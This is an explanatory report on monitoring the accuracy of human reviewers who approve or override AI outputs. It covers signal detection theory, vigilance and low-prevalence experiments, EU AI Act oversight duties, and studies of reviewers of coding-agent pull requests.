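# Monitoring the Quality of Human Review in AI-Assisted Decisions

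## Human review of AI outputs and how it can decline

In human review of AI outputs, a person approves, corrects or rejects what an AI system has produced, before or after it takes effect. Hospitals, insurers, public agencies and software firms use it as a safeguard against the system's errors. Reviewers make errors too, and their accuracy can fall even while decisions still go out on time, each with a human name attached. Monitoring the quality of review means measuring that accuracy over time and detecting when it drops. Many of the statistical methods come from industry, medicine and airport security, so it matters whether a finding comes from people who reviewed AI outputs or from other kinds of inspectors.

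### The review pipeline

A case normally moves through four steps. An AI system produces an output. A routing rule sends the output to a human reviewer or lets it through unchecked. The reviewer decides, and the decision takes effect.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist reads the scan alongside the tool's output and accepts or overrides it. If both are wrong, the patient may face a delayed diagnosis or an unnecessary intervention. An insurer might use a model to process each claim file and propose a payment. Small claims are paid without review, while a handler approves or stops payment on larger or unusual ones. In software, a coding assistant proposes a change, automated tests run, and an engineer merges the change or sends it back.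 A defect that the engineer overlooks can remain in the product for months before it causes damage.

Routing determines which AI outputs a person reviews. Some organisations send every output to a person, others only the uncertain or costly ones, and others a sample. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), points out that sampled review comes after the decision has taken effect, so the harm may already have happened. The cases that reach a reviewer or team over time form the review stream, and case mix is the composition of that stream by type and difficulty. If the insurer starts paying more of the easy claims automatically, the handlers' case mix gets harder and their accuracy may drop even though they work as before.

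Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, in which people look across many cases and change the AI system, the task or the organisation. Measuring how well reviewers perform is a form of systemic oversight.

### The rates, and a running example

Scoring a review requires a reference answer, which is the answer treated as correct when checking the AI output. A reference answer is easier to establish for a haemorrhage than for a toxic comment, where, as the EDPS notes, the right decision varies with the people affected. With a reference answer, every review falls into one of four cells. The table shows the number of reviews in each cell for a team that receives 1,000 AI outputs a week, 4% of them wrong.

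| | AI output wrong | AI output correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer changes or rejects it | 32 (caught) | about 19 (false overrides) | about 51 |
| Reviewer approves it | 8 (missed) | about 941 (rightly approved) | about 949 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The catch rate, known in medicine as sensitivity, is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects or rejects, here 32 of 40, or 80%. The miss rate is one minus the catch rate, here 8 of 40, or 20%. The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, here 2% of the 960 correct outputs. The override rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, rightly or wrongly, here about 5%. The AI error rate, known in visual search research as prevalence, is the share of outputs reaching the reviewer that are wrong, here 4%.

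The false override rate is calculated from 960 outputs a week but the catch rate from only 40, so one extra miss lowers the catch rate by 2.5 percentage points. The weekly number of misses will vary around 8 by chance alone, and control charts are designed to distinguish this variation from a real decline.

False overrides deserve more attention than they usually get because human oversight can itself introduce errors, as Gaube and colleagues stress. If each of the 19 false overrides put a wrong result into effect, the team would send out 27 wrong results a week, compared with 40 without review. In software, a false override is more likely to cause a delay. A team could raise its catch rate to 100% by rejecting everything, so the catch rate means little without the false override rate.

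### Losing the ability to tell, and leaning towards approval

A reviewer's catch rate can fall for two reasons. The reviewer may have become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or may tell them apart as well as before but require more evidence before intervening. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Gaube and colleagues apply it to AI oversight, describing an overseer who gathers cues until they seem strong enough to justify intervening.

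In the simplest version, each output leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Suspicion about correct outputs follows a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Suspicion about wrong outputs follows a curve of the same width centred on a higher value, d′ ("d-prime"), which measures the ability to tell the two apart. The reviewer overrides whenever suspicion exceeds a threshold, λ. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, this gives:

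- catch rate = Φ(d′ − λ)
- false override rate = Φ(−λ)

A catch rate of 80% and a false override rate of 2% correspond to λ = 2.05 and d′ = 2.90. The catch rate could fall to 60% either because d′ shrinks or because λ rises.

| | d′ | λ | Catch rate | False override rate | Missed per week | All overrides per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.90 | 2.05 | 80% | 2.0% | 8 | 51 |
| Reduced ability | 2.31 | 2.05 | 60% | 2.0% | 16 | 43 |
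| Shift towards approving | 2.90 | 2.64 | 60% | 0.4% | 16 | 28 |

The reviewer misses 16 errors a week in both cases, but the false override rate differs. It stays the same when ability declines and falls sharply when the reviewer leans towards approval. (A reviewer whose judgement has blurred may also start rejecting sound outputs, which raises the rate.) The distinction matters because training may restore ability but is poorly suited to a reviewer who can still see the errors and has stopped acting on weak suspicions. Real declines will often mix the two, and a given set of reviewers may not fit the equal bell curves, which are assumed for convenience.

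Leaning towards approval isn't always negligence, either. The threshold with the lowest expected cost depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs:

λ = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(share correct ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a miss)]

The reviewer in the example behaves as if a miss were about four times as bad as a false override. If the AI system's error rate halves to 2% and the reviewer's ability and this weighting stay the same, the best threshold rises to 2.30 and the catch rate falls to about 72%. Misses also fall, from 8 a week to between 5 and 6, because there are fewer errors to miss. Someone who looked only at the catch rate would conclude that review had declined.

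### Why misses stay hidden

All of this assumes that someone knows about the 8 misses, but in ordinary operation nobody does. An approval closes the case, while an override creates work, such as recalculating a payment or rewriting code, and somebody may well dispute the change. Organisations therefore learn most about the 51 outputs that the reviewer changed or rejected, which by definition include none of the misses.

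Wrong approvals are also rare. With 8 wrong outputs among about 949 approved ones, a manager who rechecked approvals at random would have to check about 119, on average, to find each miss. Some misses surface through complaints or bug reports, but these arrive late and probably aren't a representative sample. Reviewers have the same difficulty as the manager, since they get no signal that an approval was wrong.

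Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this situation "fictional human oversight", in which a person formally supervises the system but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. Their perspective paper presents no new data and does not estimate how common the problem is. They suggest tracking how often reviewers accept incorrect recommendations and how many deliberately seeded errors they detect. They also warn that a high share of unchanged approvals may reflect either a strong model or a review that is only a formality. VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, is an example of this ambiguity. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The team in the running example also approves about 95% of outputs, and it catches four in five errors.

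### Four causes on different clocks

The quickest cause of decline is fatigue within a shift. The longer people spend on a monitoring task, the less they detect, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Gaube and colleagues note that oversight often involves long stretches of passive monitoring, to which people are poorly suited, but they base this on general vigilance research, not on measurements of people reviewing AI outputs. Rest should reverse at least part of the decline, so the pattern repeats daily and doesn't show in a weekly average. If a team catches 90% of errors in the morning and 70% in the afternoon, with equal numbers of errors in each, its weekly average stays at 80%.

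Automation complacency, meaning reduced checking of a system because it is usually right, builds up over weeks. If five reviewers split the work in the running example, each handles 200 outputs a week, of which only 8 are wrong, so a reviewer who checks lightly will still be right about most of them. Kasneci and Kasneci call the resulting gap between actual and warranted reliance "calibration debt". Smooth experiences keep adding to a person's trust, and serious failures may be too rare to correct it. The EDPS likewise warns that vigilance can drop when a system rarely fails visibly. Unlike fatigue, complacency would not be expected to go away after a weekend off.

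Reviewers lose skill over months or years. A radiologist who always reads scans with the AI tool's marks visible gets less practice at finding a haemorrhage unaided. According to Gaube and colleagues, reduced practice, missing feedback and the habit of leaving mental work to the system all erode expertise. In signal detection terms, this mainly lowers d′, and rest or reminders to pay attention will not restore it.

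Workload pressure can begin the day a manager sets a new target and ease the day the queue clears. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against the incomes welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under policies and targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. Robodebt was a data-matching system, so it is only an analogy for AI review, but the mechanism seems general. Overriding usually takes longer than approving and often requires a reason, so time pressure raises reviewers' threshold for overriding. It also leaves them less time to examine each case, which reduces their ability to detect errors. Managers can add to this pressure by opposing overrides. In the same paper, the EDPS describes how employment advisers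 in Poland could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but had heavy workloads, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Experiments must determine how large each effect is among people who review AI outputs. But the timescales of these effects already matter for measurement, because a tired afternoon or a month of overload will produce clusters of misses. Such clusters are an example of autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and its own earlier values, which simple statistical methods assume does not occur.

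### What EU rules ask of human oversight

Two articles of the EU's AI Act cover human oversight, and both apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Article 14* (European Commission text, consolidated to 27 July 2026) covers how these systems are built. People must be able to oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on its output), and disregard, override or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

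The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor how the AI system operates and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months.

Neither article requires anyone to measure how accurate the reviewers are. The monitoring duty in Article 26 concerns the system, and Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to notice and override errors but does not address how often they do. The text does not say that a deployer must know what share of errors its reviewers catch to claim "effective" oversight, although that is a reasonable reading of its purpose. Gaube and colleagues also observe that compliance criteria for oversight are hard to put into practice.

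These duties do not apply yet either, as of October 2026, because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product legislation. The National Law Review includes medical devices in the product group, so an AI tool for reading scans could fall under the later date. A duty on AI literacy has applied since February 2025, but the Omnibus softened it. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

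The EDPS paper recommends more than the Act requires, but it disclaims any legal interpretation, so it is not binding. It calls for regular external audits that examine, among other things, how far operators rely uncritically on a system's outputs. It also suggests a second reviewer for critical decisions and "awareness checkpoints", which are short tasks or simulated anomalies that test whether the operator is still paying attention and record the result. It models the checkpoints on airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. An organisation that followed this advice would begin to collect the data needed to calculate a catch rate, but the paper sets no target rate.

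## Experiments on attention and reliance during repeated checking

### Vigilance over minutes

Research on vigilance grew out of the Second World War, when radar operators searching for submarines and aircraft detected fewer of them after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced this decline, now called the vigilance decrement, by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and notice when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after 30 minutes, so Mackworth recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), who trace this history in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, count 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the Medline database, but only four, before their own, of people doing their real jobs.

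The drop could reflect either a reduced ability to detect jumps or a higher threshold for reporting them. Later laboratory studies found the largest declines when events come quickly and observers have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A fast queue of AI outputs has both features. But the clock moved on whether or not the observer was ready, whereas a reviewer can usually keep a case on the screen as long as needed.

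### Monitoring automation that seldom fails

In the early 1990s Raja Parasuraman and colleagues studied a task somewhat closer to AI review. Volunteers handled several parts of a simulated flight at once, while automation monitored the gauges and occasionally failed to deal with a fault. Volunteers whose automation had constant reliability missed more of these failures than those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability. The problem did not arise when watching the gauges was the volunteers' only job.

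The automation was a simulated cockpit system, so the result carries over to AI review only by analogy. The analogy is still worrying, because most organisations would regard a stable AI error rate and a reviewer with plenty of other work as normal operation. The effect appeared within laboratory sessions, and detection rates alone don't show whether the volunteers had lost ability or raised their threshold. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) lists complacency, vigilance and trust among an operator's "hidden states" and notes that many such states are difficult to define precisely or measure directly. An organisation will therefore usually have to measure complacency's effect on the catch rate instead.

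### Rare errors and the miss rate

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for a target and varied how often one was present. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* restates these figures and lists replications with letters, road hazards, baggage X-rays and mammograms. Lack of practice with the rare target doesn't seem to explain the higher miss rate. In 4,000 searches at 1% prevalence, volunteers missed 41% of the 40 targets. They missed only 11% in the first 100 searches at 34% prevalence, which contained even fewer targets (34).

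Wolfe's group explains the effect with two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and how long they will search before giving up. When targets are rare, people need more evidence and give up sooner. Needing more evidence corresponds to a higher λ, and the least-cost formula also raises λ when errors become rarer.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between low (1–30%) and medium (40–60%) target prevalence. People were much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, with a standardised difference of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), which is very large for psychology. Their ability to tell targets from distractors did not change reliably (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The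 true shift is probably smaller than 1.80, because the smaller studies reported more extreme effects, a common sign of publication bias, and the team could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. Most of the low-prevalence conditions lay between 2% and 5%, which includes the 4% AI error rate of the running example. However, the tasks were visual searches, which are rather different from a claims handler's check of a proposed payment.

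The shift was larger when people were told after every search whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn from it how rare targets are. In recent experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, rare targets raised the threshold only when participants got feedback. Reviewers of AI outputs seldom hear whether an approval was right, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them.

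Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation for these misses in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 members of the public search for targets at a prevalence of 10% or 50%, and concluded that mind wandering caused most misses of rare targets. If they are right, the person was not weighing the evidence at all, and a reminder to act on weak suspicions would do little good. Misses would also tend to come in runs, each during a lapse of attention.

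### Professionals in test sessions and in the clinic

In one of Wolfe's baggage experiments, novices missed more targets as the session went on when 2% of bags contained one, but not when targets were common. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) looked for similar trends among radiologists and other qualified readers of medical images. It reanalysed six earlier studies as five datasets, each with 8 to 22 participants. Between 41% and 76% of the cases were abnormal, far more than in screening practice, and the readers were interpreting the images themselves, not checking an AI system. The table shows the estimated change from the start to the end of a session.

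| Images | Cases per session | Abnormal cases found | Normal cases wrongly flagged | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms (UK) | 27 | +15 points | −8 points | −16% |
| Mammograms (US) | 50 | −7 points (not significant) | −7 points (not significant) | −23% |
| Bone X-rays | 60 | −1 point (not significant) | −27 points | −18% |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | −8 points | −5 points (not significant) | not recorded |
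| Chest CT | 100 | −41 points | −3 points (not significant) | −9% |

The chest CT readers found far fewer nodules by the end, while their false alarms barely changed, which points mainly to lost ability. They gave the lowest possible rating to 10% of the scans with nodules in the first 25 cases and to 41% in the last 25. The scans scrolled past at a fixed speed, so these readers, like Mackworth's observers, could not slow down. Chest X-ray readers found fewer nodules and may also have raised fewer false alarms, which looks more like a shift towards calling cases normal. On the bone X-rays, only the false alarms fell, and that estimate depends on a statistical adjustment because readers saw 30 easier cases before 30 harder ones. The UK mammogram readers improved on both detection and false alarms, perhaps because 27 cases let them warm up without tiring them.

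Readers sped up in every dataset that recorded time. Eye tracking during the US mammogram sessions suggests that they did so by looking at each location more briefly. At the end of a session, their eyes rested on each location for about 0.6 seconds less than at the start, but reached an abnormality just as quickly.

These results are exploratory. The six studies were not designed to measure change over a session. The team chose them because it had the raw data, and it did not correct for testing many effects at once. A decline of 41 points in 100 cases is a reason to be cautious about long, machine-paced sessions, but the figure is not reliable enough to use for planning.

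In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested in a hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening work of 14 radiologists, which raised prevalence from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising an added case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study. Half of these cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Their false alarm rates were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the laboratory.

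The equal bell curves of signal detection theory can roughly separate the effect of a shifted threshold from that of a reduced ability to tell the cases apart. The laboratory rates correspond to a d′ of 1.79 and a λ of 0.61, and the clinical rates to a d′ of 1.37 and a λ of 0.84. If only the threshold had moved, the radiologists would have missed about 17% of the cancers in the clinic, not 30%. Something about clinical work may also have reduced their ability to tell the cases apart, but with 50 cancers the estimates may well be too imprecise to separate the two effects. Evans and colleagues could not vary prevalence alone, since any radiologist would have noticed a clinic in which half the women had cancer. Planted cases also make errors more frequent, so adding many of them changes the condition being tested.

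### The breast-screening trial

In the English breast-screening programme, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of around 40. If attention fades towards the end of a batch, two readers working in the same order will be least attentive on the same cases. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested a remedy in a randomised trial. In half the batches, the second reader read the cases in the opposite order to the first, so that the two readers would not be tired on the same cases. The trial covered 46 screening centres, 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Routine records from eight centres had suggested that the change might help readers find one more cancer for every 2,000 women.

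Having the two readers work in opposite orders made no detectable difference to cancer detection. They found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, so even its upper end is below the expected gain of 0.05 points. If opposite orders had made the readers alert for different women, they should also have disagreed more often, but they disagreed on 3.43% of cases with opposite orders and 3.48% with the same order.

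The trial tested a remedy, and did so only in short batches, with a median of 35 cases. In 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which could have made any effect harder to detect. *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, a summary by the trial's public funder, NIHR, adds that the findings apply only to programmes in which two people read each mammogram separately.

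In their 2024 paper, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the same data to follow individual readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. To estimate misses, they counted cancers found within three years of screening as well as those found at the time. Detection did not change significantly. The recall rate, the share of women a reader wanted to call back for further tests, fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.69% at the 100th case and 3.24% at the 200th. Mean time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Readers' threshold for recalling a woman rose, with no corresponding change in d′. A break partly reset both the recall rate and the speed.

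This shift towards approval did little visible harm. The paper's explanation is that English readers recall women on slight suspicion, so a somewhat higher threshold mostly removes recalls of women without cancer. Where reviewers intervene only on strong evidence, the same shift would lead them to miss more errors. The data also don't exclude a modest decline in detection. The odds of detection changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional cases, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 cases, that interval runs from about 21% lower odds to 3% higher.

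Other field studies are mixed. Among 148 Norwegian radiologists who read mammograms from 610,104 women, correct detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the analysis left out cancers that surfaced only later. Airport screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes, taking breaks when they chose, spotted as many fictional threats as those who worked for 20. Results look worse for long shifts. In a study described in *Fatigue in radiology*, ten trainee radiologists worked more than ten hours at a stretch, and major discrepancies between their preliminary reports and the final ones rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours. A discrepancy can be a miss or a false alarm, so the figures don't show which kind of error increased.

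The English trial is good evidence that not every reviewer's performance deteriorates after half an hour, but weaker evidence that reviewers of AI outputs will maintain theirs. The trial's readers set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. Their programme also requires them to read at least 5,000 cases a year, audit their results against those of their peers and sit an annual test set. An insurance handler with a daily target may work under none of these conditions.

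### When the first reader is an AI system

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, published in January 2026, examines a setup in which an AI system read mammograms first and a human second reader reviewed its findings, accepting or rejecting them. The second reader missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 screening observations. In 32 of these, the AI system had also missed the cancer, so the reader in effect approved a wrong output. In the other 13, the AI system had flagged the cancer and the reader dismissed the finding, which is a false override.

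The reader and the AI system therefore made the same error on more than two thirds of the overlooked cancers. Reliance on the AI system could explain this overlap, but so could cancers that are hard for anyone to see. Separating the two explanations would require readings of the same mammograms without AI. Because the counts are totals, they cannot show whether readers became more accepting of the AI system's output over minutes, sessions or weeks. Calculating a catch rate would also require the number of AI errors that readers corrected. The set contained more cancers than ordinary screening would, which, given the evidence on rare targets, should have kept readers more willing to intervene than in routine work.

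### Which measure should move, and when

These experiments suggest that different causes of decline produce different patterns. The table applies these patterns to AI review. Every row is an extrapolation, because none of the measured trends came from people checking AI outputs.

| Cause | Catch rate | False override rate | Timescale in the studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue or lapses of attention | Falls | Steady or rising | Minutes to hours |
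| Settling into a session | Steady or slightly down | Falls | Tens of cases; partly reset by a break |
| AI errors become rarer | Falls | Falls | Within a session; larger with immediate feedback |
| Reliance on consistently reliable automation | Falls | Not established | Within laboratory sessions |

Suppose the team in the running example became more reluctant to override over a session, as the English readers did, and its false override rate fell by 30%, from 2.0% to 1.4%. With d′ unchanged, its catch rate would fall from 80% to 76%. Over a week at these rates, the team would make about 13 false overrides instead of 19 and miss about 10 errors instead of 8. Nobody could distinguish two extra misses from ordinary variation in a single week. The fall in overrides would be easier to see, but on its own it might only mean the AI system had improved.

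Time per case is a poor warning sign by itself. Readers sped up in every radiology dataset that recorded reading time, including those in which accuracy rose. A sudden change from a reviewer's usual pace may still be worth checking.

Any effect that builds within a session is easiest to find by plotting reviewers' results on scored cases against the number of cases reviewed since the last break. Weekly averages are better suited to slower changes. Experiments that last hours can neither establish nor rule out a decline over months. Detecting loss of skill or slowly growing trust requires evidence from ordinary work over long periods, such as the records of code reviewers or of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance.

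## What approval rates, overrides and review times show

Most review software records who decided each case, what they decided and when. These logs take little extra effort to collect and cover months of ordinary work, so they can reveal slow changes that a laboratory session cannot. But they contain no reference answers, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from them.

### What a review log contains

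The approval rate is the share of outputs that reviewers let through unchanged. If approving and overriding are the only options, it is one minus the override rate, but many systems offer a third option. On GitHub, where developers store and review code, a reviewer can approve a pull request (a proposed code change), request changes, or comment without giving a verdict. The approval rate can then rise just because reviewers who used to comment now approve.

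An approval shows that someone accepted an output, but the output may still be wrong. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes that coding agents (AI systems that write and submit code) had made to speed up software. Project maintainers had merged all 30, but nine brought no significant improvement or made performance worse.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct outputs, but warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. In the running example, a reviewer who randomly rejected 51 of the 1,000 outputs would match the team's override rate but catch only about 2 of the 40 errors.

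Review time includes both queue time, which is how long a case waits before someone opens it, and active review time, which is how long the reviewer spends examining it. Many logs record only when the case arrived and when the decision was made, so they show only the sum of the two. In such a log, an insurance claim that waits three days and gets two minutes of attention looks like it had a three-day review. Recording when the reviewer opens the file helps separate the two, although a file can be open while no one is reading it.

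Comments and edits can show how much effort reviewers put in, but the counts may include automated activity. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where automated accounts produced about 38% of the review entries and half of the comments. A manager who counted everything could overestimate how much work the human reviewers were doing.

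Comment rates also depend on how much code is submitted. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% on the others. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor came to submit 183% more code. If reviewers left as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code, the rate per line would fall to about 35%, so each line would get less discussion even though no reviewer was commenting less. Comments per line also fell on pull requests without traces of AI use, so the fall need not be a reaction to AI-written code, although some of those pull requests probably contained AI code that the analysis could not detect.

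### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

In *Habituation at the Gate* (June 2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues looked for slow change among people who review AI outputs in their ordinary work. They used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin submitted to open-source projects. They selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, which gave 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025. They then compared each person's early reviews with their later ones.

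| Measure | Early | Late | Reviews compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 30.1% | 36.8% | First and second halves |
| Median time from opening of pull request to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | First and second halves |
| Approval rate | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenths |
| Requests for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenths |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenths |

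The rise in approvals is very unlikely to be due to chance, but only about 52% of reviewers approved more often in their second half, while 28% approved less often and 20% at the same rate. The average shift was a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions.

Comparing the first and last tenths of each person's reviews shows a larger change than comparing halves, but may exaggerate it. A GitHub reviewer can review the same pull request several times, typically commenting first and approving at the end, so a person's first reviews will lean towards comments and their last towards approval. This could matter because, with a median of 17 reviews per person, a tenth is only one or two reviews. Comparing halves reduces the problem.

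Review time was measured from when the agent opened the pull request, so most of the extra ten hours was probably time spent in the queue. The longer review times are therefore weak evidence against rubber-stamping. Yu and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent less time actively inspecting the code, but they inferred this from the 22% fall in comments and did not measure active time.

To check whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, the team collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of human-written changes and 30.7% of agent-written ones. By June, the approval rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agent-written ones. So reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, this comparison covers only approvals, not comments. It also tracks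 the whole group month by month, because only 26 people had enough agent reviews in both periods for a paired test.

### Three explanations for the rise

Yu and colleagues offer three interpretations. Reviewers may have learned from good experience that the agents deserved more trust. A growing backlog may have slowed reviews and pushed reviewers towards approval. Or reviewers may have become habituated, approving by reflex after many uneventful cases.

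The paper favours habituation combined with a growing workload as the explanation. Its main evidence is that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. Those whose rates rose by more than 10 points left 0.48 fewer comments per review, while reviewers with stable rates commented about as much as before. The paper argues that reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but inspect just as deeply.

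That reasoning is weaker than it looks. Better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. The share of comment-only reviews also fell from about 61% in the first tenth to 52% in the last, and replacing them with approvals almost automatically reduces the number of comments. Someone with good reason to trust a system would sensibly check it less, so reduced inspection is compatible with either account.

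The paper has better arguments against the idea that improvement in the agents alone explains the rise in approval. The size of the pull requests hardly changed, so later ones were not obviously simpler. In a model with both calendar date and the number of reviews a person had already done, only the number of reviews predicted approval. If better agents were the cause, the date should have mattered. But each reviewer's experience grows over time, and a few dozen reviews per person are hardly enough to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. The 108 people who reviewed more than one agent became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, 9 to 10 points. This suggests that the reviewers changed, but all of these agents also received updates during the year.

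The study can't settle the question because it doesn't measure code quality. The comparison with human-written code rules out general leniency, but approval rates would diverge in the same way if the agents' code had improved. The paper acknowledges this gap and says that rising approval would be rational if the agents did improve.

### The wording of comments as a warning sign

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, reanalyzed the same 11,429 reviews in September to see whether the language of the comments showed declining attention. They confirmed the rise in approvals and found that it was gradual, since a straight line fit better than a series of sudden steps. They also found no clear direction in the approval rate for human-written code, whereas the June paper reported a decline. Because the follow-up uses the same data, it is not an independent replication.

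The team measured four properties of 10,104 comments: variety of vocabulary, unpredictability of word choice, references to specific code, and whether the comment asked a question or proposed an action. Reviewers who were treating review as a formality might be expected to write vaguer, more repetitive comments. Although reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, none of the four measures changed consistently, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words.

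The team then tried text embeddings, which turn each comment into a list of numbers so that comments with similar meanings get similar numbers. A classifier used the embeddings to predict whether a group of five comments came from the first half ("early") or second half ("late") of a reviewer's record. Its F1 score, which combines the share of "late" predictions that are right with the share of late groups found, was 0.74. Labeling every group "late" would score 0.71, because 55% of the groups were late. The classifier correctly labeled 88% of the late groups but also labeled more than 60% of the early ones "late."

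Even a much better score would not have shown that the classifier detects habituation, because "late" refers only to a comment's position in the sequence. People write differently after a few months because they have moved to another part of the project or got to know their colleagues. The follow-up nevertheless proposes the distance between a reviewer's early and late comments as a monitoring signal. That distance might show that something has changed, but it can't distinguish a careless reviewer from one with a new assignment. Wording is also unlikely to give early warning, because the approval rate tended to shift before the frequency of references to specific code did, and there was little sign of the reverse.

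### Why override counts cannot separate the causes

The difficulty in the code-review studies comes from the arithmetic of the override rate, so a larger dataset would not remove it. Overrides are the sum of caught errors and false overrides:

override rate = AI error rate × catch rate + (1 − AI error rate) × false override rate

An organisation observes the left side of the formula, but the right side has three unknowns, and many combinations of them give the same total. The table applies the formula to the 1,000 outputs a week in the running example.

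| | AI error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors caught | False overrides | All overrides | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4% | 80% | 2% | 32 | 19 | 51 | 8 |
| Reviewers decline | 4% | 60% | 2% | 24 | 19 | 43 | 16 |
| AI system improves | 3% | 80% | 2% | 24 | 19 | 43 | 6 |
| Reviewers make fewer false overrides | 4% | 80% | 1.15% | 32 | 11 | 43 | 8 |
| AI system and reviewers both get worse | 6% | 54% | 2% | 32 | 19 | 51 | 28 |

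If the catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, overrides drop from 51 to about 43 a week and missed errors double from 8 to 16. If the AI error rate falls from 4% to 3% instead, and the reviewers work exactly as before, overrides also drop to about 43, but missed errors fall from 8 to 6. A manager who tracks only the override count can't tell which of these has happened.

Rechecking every override does not distinguish these two cases, because in both about 24 of the 43 overrides corrected a real error and about 19 were mistaken. The cases differ in the 957 approved outputs, of which 1.7% are wrong in the first case and 0.6% in the second. Detecting that difference requires rechecking approvals or giving reviewers planted cases, whose answers are known in advance.

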